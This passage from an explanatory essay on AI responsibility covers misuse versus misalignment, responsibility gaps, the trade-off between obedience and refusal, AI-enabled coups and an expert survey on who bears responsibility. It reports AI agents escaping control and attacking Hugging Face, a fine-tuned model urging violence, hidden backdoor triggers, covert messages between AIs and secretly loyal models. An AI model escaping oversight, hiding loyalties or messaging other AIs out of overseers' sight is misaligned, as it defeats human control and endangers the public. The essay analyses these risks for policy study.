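Ngo also argues that the technical defences overlap. Monitoring users for crimes requires much of the same equipment as monitoring the AI. Finding a trigger that a saboteur has hidden in a model resembles finding a model that will change its behaviour when an opportunity arises. A secret message from one AI that makes another misbehave poses a problem similar to a "jailbreak", a prompt that a person writes to get around a model's safeguards.

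Ngo thinks who is involved matters more for government policy. Terrorists might use a freely available model to build a biological weapon, which is a reason to restrict such models. A state with its own models would not need the free one, and its potential victims might need it for defence. He proposes replacing both categories with "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately. Outsiders would often not need to know whether the humans or the AIs were in charge.

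The attack on Hugging Face supports part of this. If a criminal had ordered 700 agents to break in, Hugging Face would have seen much the same intrusion and needed the same defences. However, the absence of a criminal makes a large difference to OpenAI and the courts. OpenAI could have banned a criminal's account, but instead it had to change how it trained its own models, and prosecutors have nobody to charge with ordering the attack.

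Misuse and misalignment remain easy to tell apart in narrow systems. MegaSyn can't take over a poisoner's plan, so the poisoner still has to do everything else the plan requires. Ngo's concept of coalitions doesn't cover most of the cases in the table, because Uber, Knight and the people responsible for an outdated target list were not trying to seize power.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that the traditional rule fails when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will learn. If fair blame requires knowledge and control, nobody can fairly be blamed for the result. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) summarises society's choice as either giving up learning machines or keeping them and no longer holding people responsible for what the machines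 do.

Learning did not create much of a gap in Tempe, because the decisive features of Uber's software, such as the one-second delay, were rules that people had written. The OpenAI agents are a better test because they had learned habits in training that nobody specified. But earlier escapes had shown OpenAI what kind of harm to expect.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o comes closest to the responsibility gap Matthias describes. If a company had innocently trained a customer's coding assistant on flawed code in 2024, and the assistant had persuaded someone to commit violence, it would have been hard to say who should have foreseen it. Such gaps may last only until somebody discovers and publishes the failure, though new kinds of model can create new ones.

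#### Several gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, two philosophers of technology, think Matthias describes only one of four responsibility gaps. The table applies all four to narrow systems and to general-purpose models.

| Gap | What is missing | Narrow system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who fairly deserves blame | Perhaps the flash crash, apart from the spoofing | GPT-4o's violent advice, before anyone knew of the effect |
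| Moral accountability | People who can explain to one another what happened and why | An expert could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the brakes | Researchers still disagree about why narrow training spreads |
| Public accountability | An explanation from a public body to citizens | The unpublished findings on Minab | The unexplained roles of Claude and Grok in the strikes on Iran |
| Active responsibility | People with the awareness, ability and motivation to prevent harm | Uber's self-driving division had no safety department | OpenAI staff traced a warning in June and let the test continue |

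They argue that such gaps existed before machines could learn. Large organisations have long had a "problem of many hands", in which many people each contribute a little to a bad outcome. A modern car involves even more parties: a driver, a carmaker, several software suppliers, other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards and issue licences. Each might have a legitimate excuse. People then have less reason to be careful, victims may go without compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat.

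The four categories help most with Minab. If CNN's sources are right, somebody is probably to blame, so the main gap is in public accountability, and publishing the report would do much to close it. For some of the other entries, "gap" is too lenient a word, because when a company fails to set up a safety department, somebody has failed to do their job, and it is usually possible to find out who.

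Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting a new law or more explainable software to solve everything. They favour designing the whole system of people and machines for "meaningful human control", so that it responds to the relevant human reasons and suits what people can do. For Uber, this might have meant a second employee and an alarm that sounded early enough to help. It is less clear what it would mean for the OpenAI agents, whose messages no person could have read in time.

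#### People chose to deploy it

Another reply is that no gap exists, because someone chose to deploy an unpredictable machine. A man who keeps a tiger can't excuse himself by saying that he never knows what it will do, since that gave him a reason not to keep one.

Holding people responsible for the risks they take is convincing for the OpenAI agents, since OpenAI chose to run tens of thousands of them after they had escaped. It also works for Matthias's learning lift, if the manufacturer could have limited how long the lift might leave someone waiting. But sometimes taking the risk was right. If one of Waymo's cars unforeseeably kills somebody, it would be odd to blame the company for deploying cars that, by its own figures, have probably saved other people's lives.

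Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss the view of Simpson and Müller, who accept that nobody may be to blame in such a case but deny that this is a moral problem. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. Society tolerates this if engineers have made failure as rare as is technically feasible, and if the technology minimises the risk to each person as well as the total risk. A car that was safer overall but much more dangerous to cyclists would fail the second condition.

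Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but reply that Simpson and Müller assume what they need to prove, because engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge but people still disagree about what it means for AI. This objection is stronger for general-purpose agents than for cars. Regulators can set a limit on crashes per million miles, but nobody has an equivalent measure for an agent that might write code one day and handle a company's payroll the next.

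#### Responsibility that comes with a role

A person can also take on responsibility in advance, as a ship's captain does. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that someone of high standing could accept a "blank check" of responsibility for whatever a military robot does, even if that person didn't cause the particular act. Britain's rules for self-driving cars similarly have companies take on responsibility in advance.

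Having a named person sign for a system's use suits a narrow system, because that person has a fair idea of what could go wrong. Signing for whatever a general-purpose agent might do is much riskier. If Maven had required a named officer to sign for every target with an expired record, it would at least be clear whom to ask about the school.

A role can also become a moral crumple zone, meaning that the person in it takes the blame for failures they had little control over. This partly happened to Vasquez. Whoever is responsible for a system should therefore have the power to delay or stop it, and enough standing to use that power without losing their job.

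### The cost of obedience

Most of the accidents in the table would have been less likely if the system had done what people intended. Making systems better at this is therefore an obvious way to reduce accidents, but it also makes them more useful to someone who wants to do harm. MegaSyn, for example, searched for poisons as thoroughly as it had searched for medicines.

A simple model shows when this matters:

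expected harm per use = (1 − *m*) × (1 − *g*) × *A* + *m* × *b* × *M*

Here *m* is the share of owners who are malicious. The system does what a well-meaning owner wants with probability *g*, and what a malicious owner wants with probability *b*. *A* is the average harm when it fails a well-meaning owner, and *M* is the average harm when it obeys a malicious one. For simplicity, we assume that disobeying a malicious owner does no harm.

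In this invented example, one owner in 1,000 is malicious and *A* is 1.

| | Limited system (*M* = 100) | Powerful system (*M* = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys everyone 90% of the time | 0.19 | 9.10 |
| Obeys everyone 99% of the time | 0.11 | 9.91 |
| Obeys well-meaning owners 99% of the time and malicious ones 10% | 0.02 | 1.01 |

Greater obedience to everyone makes the limited system safer and the powerful one more dangerous. With these numbers, the effect reverses when *M* reaches 999. Obedience is nearly always good in a route planner or a lift, which is part of the common argument's appeal. A powerful system produces the best result when it refuses selectively, but then the system or its developer must be able to tell the two kinds of owner apart.

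Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought consider an extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed others to help them, and soldiers and officials can refuse. AI systems able to do those people's work would remove this check. The report describes three dangers:

- A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
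- A developer could build a secret loyalty into its models, which might then spread to the government and armed forces that use them.
- A few people could have exclusive access to systems that are far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking.

Proposed remedies include training AI to refuse to help with coups, auditing models for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful capabilities.

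The danger grows as AI becomes easier to control, and it requires neither an AI with its own aims nor a single general-purpose system. A drone that only flies where its owner sends it can replace a soldier who might have refused to fire on a crowd. The intent would be entirely human, as the common argument predicts, but the owner would no longer need a soldier's consent to act on it.

A sceptic might doubt that anyone could rely on such systems. In his exchange with Krueger, Bensinger counts a would-be dictator's failure to control his AI as an accident, because what the dictator wanted no longer matters. If alignment remains unsolved, plotters who use AI to stage a coup could easily lose control of it. Bensinger thought that if people did solve alignment, the risk of global totalitarianism would be small but worth taking seriously. The danger of AI obeying plotters therefore becomes more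 pressing as AI gets easier to control, though plotters might also overestimate their control and attempt a coup while alignment is still unsolved.

A stronger objection to the remedies is that an AI that refuses to help with a coup has to judge which orders are legitimate, and it may get this wrong. During a disputed election or an invasion, a lawful emergency order could look much like an attempt to seize power. A military AI that refused such an order would cause the kind of accident that obedience is meant to prevent. Clear written rules would help in ordinary times, but they would help less in a coup, which often begins with a dispute over what the rules are.

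Refusal training also doesn't protect against a developer who secretly trains the model to make an exception. Detecting that takes an outside audit, and researchers don't yet have reliable ways to find a well-hidden loyalty. Wider access adds risk too, since each additional institution with a powerful system is another place where somebody could steal or misuse it. Ngo observes that people who worry about small groups tend to fear spreading AI widely, while those who worry about large ones fear concentrating it.

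Sharing control of the systems among a few accountable institutions seems a reasonable compromise. No single leader could then direct all the systems, and most criminals still couldn't get access to them. This arrangement would work less well in a country where one party already controls all the institutions.

### Whom experts hold responsible

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should deal with AI's risks and who is most exposed to them. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

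The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, and rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they scored seven kinds of party from 1 to 5 on responsibility and on vulnerability. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's website, defines responsibility as a mixture of an obligation to lead, the skills and resources to act, and a causal role in the harm.

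| Party | Typical responsibility | Typical vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 4–5 | 3–4 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4–5 | |
| Companies that supply computing power or data | Comparatively low | 2 |
| Users | At most moderate | 4–5 |
| Other people whom AI affects | 2–3 | 4–5 |

These are median ratings across most of the risks. For malicious use and the safety of AI systems themselves, raters were especially likely to agree that general-purpose developers were responsible. Saeri and colleagues explain that one model can assist with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard in the model can reduce several risks at once. This reasoning is close to Calabresi's idea of putting the cost of a harm on whoever can prevent it most cheaply.

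Individual experts disagreed about who was responsible for particular risks. One held deployers mostly responsible for over-reliance, since they can ignore a developer's safeguards and may profit from doing so. Another singled out developers of specialised biological models as responsible for weapons risks. A third thought users should bear more responsibility for discrimination than developers of general-purpose AI, comparing the developer to a knife manufacturer who could prevent stabbings only by selling blunt knives. One expert thought governments should take responsibility for addressing misalignment, because only they could slow an international race.

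One dissenting expert gave governments a low score for fraud, arguing that holding them responsible for it would be like holding judges responsible for crime. This expert thought a regulator's job is to make others deal with the risk. The disagreement arises partly because the question did not distinguish between who should act and who should make others act.

The website uses "responsibility gap" to mean the mismatch between those who are responsible and those who are vulnerable, which is a different problem from the one Matthias described. The experts can name a responsible party, and the worry is that this party will not suffer enough from its own mistakes. Saeri and colleagues note that aviation and medicine have the same mismatch and manage it with enforced standards and liability. Competition makes the problem worse for AI, because a developer that slows down falls behind its competitors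 while everyone shares the benefit.

The experts emphasized developers' responsibility, whereas in Tempe the operator took the criminal blame. The two are not directly comparable, because Uber's software was narrow and the experts were mostly saying who should prevent future harm. Their emphasis fits the Hugging Face attack much better, and hindsight can't explain the fit because they gave their ratings months before the attack.

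The experts also estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. They put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations carried on as they were. For the concentration of power, the closest match to Davidson and his co-authors' concern, the average estimate was 18%, falling to 11% if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. For weapons and cyberattacks, the estimate fell from 21% to 12% with such precautions.

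These figures are less alarming than they look, because "catastrophe" could mean $100 billion in losses as well as more than a million deaths. One expert treated the $100 billion as $20 billion a year and thought that fraud already exceeded that. Saeri and colleagues warn against calculating a combined chance by treating the 18 risks as independent, because the risks are probably linked and the experts never estimated a combined chance. That calculation would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years if each risk had exactly a 10% chance.

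The panel was also far from a random sample. Some members had nominated themselves, 79% came from Europe or North America, and only nine worked at leading AI companies. People who study a risk may overrate it, and few of these experts had a record of accurate forecasting. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design but had no part in the analysis.

Better forecasters would not settle much about responsibility. Agreement was strongest about who bore primary responsibility and much weaker about who bore a moderate share. Saeri and colleagues attribute that disagreement mainly to values, such as how much blame belongs to a distant cause. A regulator with a clear duty but no staff could also get the same score as a company with plenty of staff but no legal duty. The study did not cover which precautions would work, so a high score for developers is a reason to look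 for safeguards they could add, but not evidence that good ones exist.
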